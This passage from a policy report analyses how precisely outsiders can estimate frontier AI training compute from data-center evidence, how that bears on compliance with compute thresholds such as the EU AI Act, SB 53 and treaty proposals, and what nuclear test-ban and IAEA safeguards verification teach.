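The chip count supports this choice. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Crusoe, the site's developer, disclosed that each building has 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. At 2.09 kW per chip, they need 104.5 MW of IT power. Multiplying by 1.4, Epoch AI's usual ratio of total to IT power for companies other than the largest cloud providers, gives 146 MW of total power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed 421 MW of IT power in March 2026, before Epoch AI had confirmed that buildings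 5 to 8 were operating. If that figure covers the first four buildings, each has about 105 MW of IT power.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps because they have different weaknesses. A permit shows how much backup power a company planned, but the plan may be out of date. A recent satellite image shows the cooling equipment installed, but estimating power from that equipment adds a wide error. Epoch AI trusts chip counts more than cooling equipment, but chip counts are harder to obtain.

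The six estimates agree more closely than the cooling model's accuracy would predict. If each had an independent error with a 90% factor of 1.54, the highest would typically be about 1.9 times the lowest. The actual ratio is 1.37, and a ratio that small would occur only about one time in 25 under that assumption. Either most of the sources are more accurate than the cooling model, which is likely for direct reports, or some of their errors are shared. For instance, Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave both the site's power capacity and its number of chips. Even if those figures count as separate sources, they come from one company and perhaps one design document.

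Taken at face value, the scatter among the six estimates suggests a 90% factor of about 1.2 for each estimate and about 1.09 for their average, but scatter doesn't show an error that all six share.

Even a perfect cross-check of this kind would remove only the easier part of the uncertainty. If the example site's power and chip type were both known exactly, and number format still contributed a factor of 1.5, the total factor for training compute would still be 4.0, because six estimates of a building's power don't show how much of that power one training run used.

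### Why compute inferred from benchmarks can't predict capability

Benchmark scores might seem to offer the missing second estimate. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI works backwards from its model's results:

1. It collects models whose training compute and benchmark scores are both known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute.
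3. It finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score.
4. It checks the fit by leaving out some of the results, and combines the estimate with anything else known about the developer's computing resources.

If an observer uses a curve to estimate a model's compute from its score, then puts that estimate back into the same curve to predict the score, the result is just the original score. The prediction would look perfect even if the compute estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

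On the example site's invented index, the reference model took 2.0×10²⁶ FLOP and scored 160, and a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points. A model that scores 170 would therefore appear to have taken 2.0×10²⁷ FLOP. If its developer is three times as efficient as the reference, the model actually took 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP. The higher figure is effective compute, which already includes that efficiency. An observer who multiplied it by three to account for efficiency would count the same advantage twice and predict a score of about 175.

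Inferred compute values can also make the relationship between compute and capability look too reliable. Suppose developers differ in efficiency by a 90% factor of 3, and half the models in a dataset have compute values read off the compute-capability curve. Those models lie exactly on the curve, which halves the squared scatter around it and reduces the apparent factor to 2.2. Using that figure in an error budget would understate the uncertainty about a new developer. Epoch AI therefore advises excluding such estimates from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

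*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* builds a capability scale from test results without assuming how capability depends on training compute or time. Researchers can therefore compare its scores with independently measured compute without circular reasoning.

Inferring compute from benchmarks is still legitimate when the goal is to estimate how much compute a released model took. An observer could pool the benchmark estimate with one based on the data center, since the two rely on very different evidence. However, the benchmark estimate depends on the developer's efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI limited the comparison to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. A developer that is much more efficient than its comparison group will appear to have used more compute than it did, which may be one reason outsiders overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's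 models.

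## How narrow must the interval be to judge compliance with a limit?

The example site's training compute has a median estimate of 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP and a 90% factor of 4.7. An observer who uses this estimate to judge compliance with a limit can mistakenly judge a compliant party in violation (a false alarm) or a violating party compliant (a miss). How narrow the interval must be depends on how often the observer can tolerate each mistake and how large a violation must be to matter.

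### How large a violation can the estimate reveal?

Suppose the observer raises an alarm whenever the estimate is above a fixed level, A. A party that used exactly the limit, L, has complied, but one time in 20 the estimate for it will be too high by more than the 90% factor, k. Keeping false alarms down to 5% therefore requires

A = L × k

For a violator that used R times the limit, the estimate will be too low by more than k one time in 20. Keeping misses down to 5% requires R × L ÷ k to be at least A, so the smallest violation the test reliably catches is

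R = k², or ln R = 3.29σ

For the example site, R is about 22. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the observer would raise an alarm at 4.7×10²⁷ FLOP and would reliably catch only runs above 2.2×10²⁸ FLOP. Catching a twofold violation with the same error rates would require a 90% factor of √2, or about 1.4.

The next table gives the chance of an alarm at three levels of accuracy. The factor of 1.7 comes from the earlier calculation for an observer who can use an audited log of the company's chip-hours.

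| True training compute | Alarm if k = 4.7 | Alarm if k = 1.7 | Alarm if k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 0.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Exactly the limit | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 times the limit | 18% | 69% | 95% |
| 5 times the limit | 52% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 times the limit | 79% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 22 times the limit | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Tolerating more mistakes helps somewhat. Allowing 10% of each kind lowers R to 11 at the example site, while allowing only 1% raises it to about 80. If the observer raised the alarm at the limit itself, it would catch a 4.7-fold violation 95% of the time, but it would also flag half of all developers exactly at the limit. A developer that wanted no more than a 5% chance of being flagged would have to stay below 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP, so the test would in effect lower the limit almost fivefold.

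Because R is the square of the 90% factor, it grows quickly as the estimate becomes less precise. If the example site's errors all had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, R would be 77 instead of 22. Even in Epoch AI's Confident class, where the developer has reported nearly everything, R is about 10. It is about 100 in the Likely class and 1,000 in the Speculative class.

Limits on capability are even harder to check from outside. Pachocki's article on loss, as Kaplan describes it, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. An outsider can't measure the loss of an unreleased model and would have to rely on effective compute. The factor of 7.0 for the example site's effective compute gives an R of 49, which corresponds to about 17 index points, or more than a year of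 frontier progress.

### One estimate against several limits

An estimate too imprecise to judge compliance with one limit can be precise enough for another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the proposals leave the number open. The other four (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025; Scher and colleagues, 2025; Miotti and colleagues, 2025; Aguirre, 2025) set thresholds that range over five orders of magnitude. Some of these thresholds prohibit larger runs, while others only require a license or monitoring.

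| Limit | Where it appears | Estimate ÷ limit | Chance that the example site's run exceeded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues (monitoring) | 67,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues (prohibition) | 670 | Over 99.9% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act; Al Ramiah and colleagues (prohibition); Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (license) | 67 | Over 99.9% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 6.7 | 98% |
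| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (prohibition) | 0.67 | 34% |

If the estimate is above the limit, the third column also gives the largest 90% factor at which the observer could be 95% sure that the run exceeded the limit. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, that maximum is 6.7. The example site's factor is 4.7, so the observer could be 95% sure that its run exceeded the limit. To be 95% sure that the run stayed under 10²⁷ FLOP, the observer would need a factor of 1.5 or less.

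The 98% also changes proportionally less than the 34% under different assumptions. In the simulated version of the estimate, which allows for slower chips and 16-bit training, the chances are roughly 96% and 21%. With a correlation of 0.3 between all the errors, they are 93% and 38%.

The figures above 99.9% are less certain than they look, because the formula assumes that the site trained a model at all. If there were a one in 20 chance that the site only served users during those 90 days, no chance in the table could exceed 95%. At a utilization of 0.4, the whole site could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten hours, 10²⁶ in four days and 10²⁷ in 40 days. The site could easily exceed the lower limits, so the observer mostly needs to know what the company was doing there.

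An outside observer can judge compliance with a limit on computing speed more easily than with a limit on a training run, because speed doesn't depend on utilization, duration or capacity share. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters with fast networking, but a later order revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The example site's peak is 7.2×10²⁰ FLOP/s. The errors in power, chip type and number format give a 90% factor of 2.3, so R falls from 22 to about 5, and the site is almost certainly above 10²⁰.

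Three of the treaty proposals include limits of this kind. Aguirre would prohibit systems faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A system running continuously at that speed would take 116 days to reach the proposal's other limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues set the speed limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so reaching the same total would take more than three years. Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running for nine months in FP8 at a utilization of 0.5 could perform about 3.7×10²³ FLOP, below the proposal's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. An observer who can determine a site's speed could therefore check these limits without knowing how the developer divides its chips.

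### Prior belief and the cost of mistakes

The 98% and 34% are based only on the estimate from the data center, but an observer usually has some idea of how large a run the developer was likely to attempt. Suppose the observer looked at similar companies and expected a run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP, with a 90% factor of 4.7. Pooling this expectation with the data center estimate, which is equally uncertain, gives a median of 3.7×10²⁶ FLOP and a factor of 3.0. The chance that the run exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP drops from 34% to 7%, while the chance that it exceeded 10²⁶ stays at about 97%.

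The reliability of an alarm depends on how common violations are. If a test wrongly flags 5% of compliant parties and misses 5% of violators, only 16% of its alarms are correct when one party in 100 is a violator. When one in ten is, 68% are correct, and the figure reaches 95% only when half of all parties are violators.

A low false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when there are many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of power. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of them would produce 17 to 66 false alarms. Ansari notes that no published study gives a false positive rate for methods that detect training from power use, so nobody can say whether 5% is realistic for them.

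What the observer should do with a probability depends on the costs. If p is the chance of a violation, acting has the lower expected cost when

p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

At a 34% chance of a violation, the observer should act if a false alarm would do less than about half as much harm as a miss. At 7%, a false alarm would have to do less than a fourteenth as much harm. Both harms depend on the action. Asking a developer for its records does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a 34% chance could easily justify it. Imposing a penalty or leaving a treaty on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

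Current laws in the EU and California let developers train models above their thresholds but impose extra duties on them when they do. Even proof that a run was above the threshold therefore wouldn't prove a violation. An outside estimate can at most suggest that a developer has a large model it hasn't reported.

### How accurate must a developer's own estimate be?

The EU relies on developers to estimate their own training compute. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the AI Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP carry systemic risk, and providers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that threshold. They must keep records of how they estimated the compute, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

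An estimate 30% too high is off by a factor of 1.3, and one 30% too low is off by a factor of 1.43. WilmerHale gives no probability for the margin. If the margin is a 90% interval, R is between 1.7 and 2.0, so the Commission asks for roughly the accuracy needed to catch a twofold violation. The example site's interval is far too wide to meet that standard.

Developers can meet it because they know what outsiders have to guess. The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in an annex to its guidelines, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents a similar pair and discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared runs. The hardware method needs the same inputs as the formula for the example site. A developer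 that knows its chips, number format and chip-hours has to estimate only utilization, and even Epoch AI's typical range for utilization would put its compute estimate within a factor of 1.3.

At this level of accuracy, the definition of training compute matters. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining once made up 90–99% of the total, so adding up pretraining and post-training was a workable rule. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data, train reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning) and distill larger models, and existing rules often leave these out. Counting the operations that a chip repeats to save memory can by itself raise the total by a factor of 1.27. That difference hardly matters to an observer whose 90% factor is 4.7, but it would take up most of a 30% margin.

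Self-reporting also depends on developers being honest. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the now-revoked US order all relied on developers' figures, and that none created an independent technical way to check them.

### Anthropic's case for 10²⁵ FLOP

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point, and since June 2026 it has argued for 10²⁵. According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that the higher threshold misses some quite capable models, as Anthropic's own compute figures show. He added that relying on that threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, and he considers this greater effect reasonable. He also wants regulators to look at what models can do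 and how much AI speeds up research.

Amodei made the June proposal in an essay. The Chinese report *Anthropic 万字长文* (新浪科技, 2026) describes the proposal as mandatory regulation for leading companies, with the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold alongside thresholds of $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in AI research spending. It would let governments block models that tests showed to be catastrophically dangerous. If a company publishes audited accounts, outsiders can check the financial figures more easily than a FLOP total, though they can learn little about any one training run from revenue.

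Progress in algorithms gives some support for a lower limit. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵ about 15 months later. With the range assumed earlier, from threefold to twelvefold a year, the delay is between 11 and 25 months. A tenfold cut in the limit therefore offsets one or two years of progress, after which regulators would face the same problem again. *Training Compute Thresholds* warned that efficiency gains would weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk, and that some models with low training compute could still be dangerous.

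Critics worry about which other developers a lower threshold would cover. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected to a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. He said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Ansari notes that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months while the EU's threshold has stayed fixed. At that rate, the compute used in frontier runs grows tenfold in about 20 months. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly.

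The compute needed for a given capability is falling about as fast as the compute in frontier runs is rising. A regulator who cares about fixed dangers, such as help with building weapons, has reason to lower the limit over time, while one who wants to cover only the leading companies has reason to raise it.

### When the monitored party can influence the inputs

All the error rates above hold only if the errors are unrelated to what the developer wants. That is a reasonable assumption for a company that ignores the observer, but a violator has a reason to make its compute look small. Epoch AI's finding that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 describes data centers whose owners had little reason to mislead anyone. The observer can't infer from it how often the method would fail at a site whose owner was trying to make it fail, and a test that misses 5% of violations at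 ordinary sites could miss every deliberate one.

The square-root rule fails for the same reason. It relies on independent errors partly canceling, but a developer chooses the number format, the length of the run and the share of the site, and can push all three in the same direction. Adding more sites or estimates doesn't help if one party influences them all.

The observer then has to replace probabilities with bounds. For each input, the observer takes the value that allows the most computation among those the evidence can't rule out, then multiplies these values together. This method made Superfund's risk estimates far too cautious, but it is appropriate here because the inputs no longer vary by chance.

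Suppose the observer trusts the example site's 300 MW and the identification of its chips, but nothing the developer says about how it uses them. The developer could have devoted the whole site to one FP8 run at a utilization of 0.5 for nine months, which is about the longest run that makes economic sense. The upper bound is then 8.5×10²⁷ FLOP. If the cooling capacity were twice the estimate, as product specifications allow, the bound would be 1.7×10²⁸ FLOP. The lower bound is zero, since the site may not have trained anything.

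An upper bound of this kind can show that a party complied with a limit, but not that it violated one. On the same assumptions, a site with less than about 35 MW of IT power couldn't exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in nine months. The example site is too large to be cleared this way, but that isn't evidence that its owner did anything wrong.

To lower the bound, the observer must verify facts about how the developer used the site. For example, if inspectors confirmed that half the chips served users throughout the period, the bound would fall by half. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate that power readings alone could leave room for hidden computation of up to 1.16 times a machine's declared capacity, and that the strictest extra checks, including re-running the declared work, would reduce this to about 6%.

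Software that recognizes AI training from patterns in power and network use has the same weakness as the statistical estimates. Ansari reports that this software has reached 95% accuracy in data centers whose operators cooperate, but that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to evade it.

### Sites the observer hasn't found

Even a perfect estimate for one site doesn't show what the same party does elsewhere. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared ones. The second task requires accounting for everything that known data centers do and making sure that no other data centers exist.

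Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. For every unit of capacity in the database, probably about 1.2 units are outside it, but the number could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3. Most of this capacity could be missing for reasons other than secrecy. Some sites are too obscure to appear in the news or in other databases, many are smaller than 100 MW, and Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from above. Many local governments also don't publish permits online.

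Incomplete coverage makes the absence of an alarm weak evidence of compliance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a party carried out a tenfold violation, and that any unit of the world's capacity was equally likely to host it. The observer has a 46% chance of covering the site and, if it does, a 79% chance of raising an alarm, which gives a 36% chance overall. If no alarm comes, the chance of a violation falls from 10% to only about 7%, or to between 4% and 8% over the interval for coverage. But a violator wouldn't choose its site at random. If it was sure to use one that the observer didn't know about, the absence of an alarm would leave the chance at 10%.

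The lower the limit, the smaller the site that could break it. The next table is based on a single nine-month run in FP8 at a utilization of 0.5, as was the upper bound for the example site.

| Limit | H100-equivalents needed | IT power with B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 43 | 35 kW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 430 | 350 kW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,300 | 3.5 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 43,000 | 35 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, provided nobody is hiding them. Larger sites have cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of their size, while smaller ones look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The evidence comes from a single study, in which an automated classifier found every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

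Only the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP requires a site clearly above 10 MW. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP may suit domestic laws that depend on self-reporting, but satellite images alone couldn't enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of verification to fail as limits get lower. They consider tracking new chips and monitoring known sites more robust, because almost all advanced chips come from a few factories and inspectors can check chips one at a time.

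Chip sales give a rough upper bound on how much compute could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were equal to an H100 and all were used for one nine-month training run, they could perform about 2.3×10²⁸ FLOP, or 23 times the highest limit in the treaty proposals. A hidden cluster that large is very unlikely, but the chip records don't rule it out.

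### Would audited compute accounts be accurate enough?

Audited accounts would replace most of the observer's guesses with the company's own records. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the company's log of its computing work would link each research job to its code and data. Its public report would include the auditor's unresolved discrepancies, an estimated error rate, the ratios used to convert between chips, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says don't improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the report where false statements carry penalties, at first as part of their SB 53 safety framework and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law.

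If the error is held to about 6%, which Dean and Larsen think is possible, the total factor for the example site's training compute is 1.7 and R is 2.9. An auditor who could read the code would also know the number format. That would reduce the factor to 1.4 and R to 2, making the estimate just accurate enough to catch a twofold violation.

That calculation still treats the 6% as random error, but a cheating company would use all of it. Over 90 days at a utilization of 0.4, 6% of the example site could perform 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, more than SB 53's threshold. For a company with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025, 6% would be enough for a run of 6.4×10²⁶ FLOP. A large company could therefore hide an entire model above most of the proposed limits within an error that is a small percentage of its compute.

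The method works better for its intended purpose of limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen consider a cap of 15%. If the company mislabeled 6% of all its compute, a reported 15% could actually be 21%, or 1.4 times the cap. They published the plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. No one has yet tested the 6% figure on a company trying to deceive its auditor.

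## How did nuclear treaties deal with errors of this kind?

Arms control negotiators also had to work with uncertain estimates. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and each country had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic recordings. Measurements at the test sites helped settle the dispute over these estimates. Inspectors of civilian nuclear plants need to notice a few kilograms of plutonium missing from several tonnes. At large plutonium plants, the measurement error is still too big for this, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

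### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how analysts turned those waves into a yield, the energy of the explosion. They measured the size of the waves on a logarithmic scale called magnitude and used the relation

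magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B came from explosions of known yield, mainly American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias correction adjusts for geology. The formula uses the logarithm of yield, so an error of e in the magnitude multiplies the estimated yield by 10 to the power e/B.

The constants the US government used were classified, but the study includes a formula for one type of seismic wave that travels close to the surface. Its slope near 150 kilotons works out to about 0.76. With that slope, a magnitude that is 0.1 too high makes the estimated yield 1.35 times too high, and an error of 0.3 makes it 2.5 times too high. Readings from individual stations typically scattered by 0.3 to 0.4 units, or 0.1 to 0.15 after corrections for local geology, so analysts averaged readings from many stations.

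American officials described the resulting yield estimates as accurate to a "factor of two". In 1974 the phrase meant a 90% interval, but by the 1980s it meant a 95% interval, so the same words described a more accurate method. With a 95% interval, the log spread is 0.35, and the compliance test with 5% error rates reliably detects only yields of about 3.2 times the limit or more. The next table applies that test to the accuracies under discussion in 1988.

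| 95% factor | Method | Alarm level | Smallest violation reliably caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Official figure for Soviet tests | 268 kt | 480 kt, or 3.2 times the limit |
| 1.5 | Several seismic methods combined, test site not calibrated | 211 kt | 296 kt, or 2.0 times |
| 1.3 | Seismic methods at a calibrated site, or a cable next to the explosion | 187 kt | 233 kt, or 1.6 times |

Even the first row is far better than the example site, where the smallest violation the test reliably catches is 22 times the limit.

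The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates left less room for cheating than it seemed to. A 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below. The chance that two such explosions would both be measured that low was about 1 in 1,600, and for all of three it was about 1 in 64,000. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but the same study attributes most of the uncertainty about Soviet yields to systematic error, which affects every test at a site alike. If half of the variance in the errors, on a log scale, were shared across tests, the chances would be about 1 in 220 for two explosions and 1 in 600 for three.

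### Hot rock and cold rock

The main systematic error came from the rock deep below the test sites. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock beneath its test site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. Analysts relied most on P waves, which are fast seismic waves, and the same explosion had a P-wave magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 units higher at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada. If the slope of 0.76 also held for P waves, an analyst using the uncorrected Nevada formula would have read a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test as 370 to 500 kilotons.

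The US government applied a correction and raised it several times as the evidence improved. Seismologists still disagreed about its size when President Reagan reported to Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. People who suspected cheating pointed to Soviet tests with magnitudes well above those of American 150-kiloton tests, and to a marked rise in the largest Soviet explosions about two years after the signing.

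About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had best estimates above 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about as many American tests did when analyzed the same way. A country that tests right at the limit should expect half of its tests to produce estimates above it. If estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons have a 92% chance of producing at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more. The office concluded that the overall pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance. The later rise could have had an innocent cause, such as moving larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed the accusations of Soviet violations to a failure to properly account for geology.

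The accusation depended heavily on the bias correction. With a correction of 0.35, the yields estimated from P-waves for the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons. With a correction of 0.25 and the same assumed slope, the average would have been about 200. More recordings from the same distant stations couldn't have shown which correction was right.

### Measuring at the test site

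Combining methods reduced random error. At the Nevada site, yields estimated from P waves had a 95% uncertainty factor of 1.45, and two other seismic methods had factors of 1.74 and 2.13. Researchers combined all three and got a factor of 1.33, which matches the pooling formula for independent errors. At the Soviet site, the same combination would have given a larger factor, about 1.5 to 1.6, because all three methods needed adjustments that nobody had yet measured there.

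Calibration could remove most of that remaining error. If a country sets off an explosion of known yield at its test site, foreign seismologists can compare it with every other explosion in the same rock, including past ones. But they need a figure for that yield that they can trust. Analyzing the radioactive debris gives the yield to within about 10%, but can reveal how the weapon works.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. They measure how fast the cable shortens to get the shock wave's speed, and estimate the yield from that. Above 50 kilotons, the estimate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of about 1.3 of the true yield. For explosions near the treaty limit, an error of one meter in the distance between the cable and the bomb shifts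 the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

The administration wanted CORRTEX used at every test above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment expected calibrated seismic methods to do just as well without foreign staff at each test. It also noted that an uncertainty factor of two had been considered adequate in 1974, and that many people believed 1.3 had become the new standard only because CORRTEX could achieve it.

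According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987, and the two governments agreed to compare their methods on real explosions. In August and September 1988 they measured one test in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, with scientists from both sides present at each. An official statement in the Reagan Library (1988) said the results showed CORRTEX was effective and unintrusive. Van der Vink and Paine recount that the Senate consented unanimously on September 25, 1990, after the two countries had negotiated detailed verification protocols. The treaty was ratified that December, 16 years after it was signed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists both seismic monitoring and on-site shock-wave measurement among the final verification methods.

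### Plutonium that doesn't add up

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In plants that handle material in bulk, such as powders and solutions, its basic tool is a balance. The operator measures what was there at the start of a period, what came in, what went out and what is there at the end. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

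MUF = starting inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, MUF would be zero. In practice it isn't, so the agency compares it with its standard deviation, σ_MUF, which combines the errors of all the measurements. These errors are amounts of material rather than multiplying factors. Subtracting one large quantity from another leaves a small difference with nearly all the error of the large ones, so an error of a small percentage in the large quantities can be much bigger than the amount the inspector is looking for.

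The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded. For plants that reprocess spent fuel into plutonium, it expects the measurement error in the plant's plutonium accounts to have a standard deviation of about 1%. At a hypothetical plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten times the significant quantity.

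The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the false alarm rate for accounting at 5% or less and the "high" probability of detection at 90%. At the 8-tonne plant, with a 5% false alarm rate, a loss would have to reach about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities, for an inspector to have a 90% chance of detecting it. A loss of 8 kg would raise an alarm only 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing. To detect 8 kg with 90% probability, the inspector would have to reduce the standard deviation to 2.7 kg, or 0.03% of the year's plutonium.

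Operators can draw up balances more often, a practice called near-real-time accountancy. If the plant did this every month and the error stayed at 1%, each balance would have an error of 6.7 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would raise an alarm about a third of the time. But with a 5% false alarm rate each month, a plant with no missing material would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Monthly balances help less against someone who takes a little at a time. If the monthly errors were independent, the total error for the year would be 23 kg, but if a badly calibrated instrument caused the same error every month, it would still be 80 kg.

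An operator could also remove material deliberately and pass off the loss as measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). Its inspectors therefore check how the operator takes measurements as well as the results. They watch how staff calibrate instruments, give the staff standards of known composition to measure, and take samples for the agency's own laboratories to analyze.

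Inspectors also use methods that don't depend on weighing plutonium accurately. Cameras record activity while inspectors are away. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and some use a fiber-optic loop and a battery-powered circuit to log each opening. Inspectors compare the building with the country's declared design to help find places where material could leave unmeasured. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, so the agency measures the material again to settle the question. Inspectors have less need to remeasure material whose seal is intact.

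These measures don't convince everyone. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the advisers who proposed the IAEA's numerical goals in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues for forbidding large commercial nuclear fuel plants unless there are highly credible assurances against significant diversions.

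### Where the test ban fits AI compute

Outside observers of a data center can make the same kind of error as the seismologists, in which one wrong assumption can distort many estimates at once. The remedy could also be similar. A developer could carry out a training run of known size while outsiders estimated its size from power and cooling, just as the two governments measured each other's explosions.

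Such a test would remove less of the error than the one at Semipalatinsk did. Even if it settled the chip type, number format and utilization at the example site, the 90% factor for training compute would fall only from 4.7 to 3.9, because the length of the next run and its share of the site would remain unknown. The calibration would also go out of date, because developers replace their chips and software every few years, whereas the rock under a test site stays the same for the life of a treaty.

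A nuclear explosion sends a signal that seismometers can record thousands of kilometers away, and the signal's strength depends directly on the explosion's yield, which the treaty limits. Observers outside a data center can mostly see how much computing it could do, rather than how much it has done. A country developing nuclear weapons may also want to test repeatedly, and each illegal test is another chance to be caught, whereas an AI developer might need only one illegal training run.

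The biggest difference is that the nuclear limit kept the same meaning over time. American scientists fixed the kiloton at 10¹² calories during the Manhattan Project because "a thousand tons of TNT" had proved imprecise. Small ambiguities remained about which energy to count, similar to the question of whether repeated operations count toward training compute, but a 150-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1990 as in 1974. A FLOP is also a fixed unit, but developers can get more capability from it every year. Even at 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate of progress, the effective compute of a training run exactly at a compute limit would have grown more than 600-fold in the 16 years between the treaty's signing and its ratification.

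### Where plutonium accounting fits

Nuclear-style accounting suits chips better than it suits computation. At plants where nuclear material comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero and investigates any other result. Inspectors could hold chip owners to the same standard, because chips can also be counted individually. Researchers have proposed placing monitoring devices next to chips, which would play a role similar to that of the seals and cameras used in nuclear inspections.

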